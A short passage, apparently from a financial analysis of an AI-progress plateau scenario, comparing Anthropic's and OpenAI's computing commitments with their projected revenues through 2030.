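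A long plateau would also leave both companies with computing they couldn't easily pay for. Cape Fear Advisors' figures suggest that Anthropic's longer-term commitments come to at least $44 billion in 2028, more than half of its revenue in the low version. But Anthropic can end a large SpaceX contract with 90 days' notice, and another $214 billion of its commitments are conditional or can be terminated.

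OpenAI's problem would be bigger. It plans to spend about $856 billion on computing and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030, but in this scenario its total revenue over those years would be about $240 billion to $555 billion. It would have to cut its planned spending by at least $300 billion or persuade investors to cover the difference without a better model to show them.
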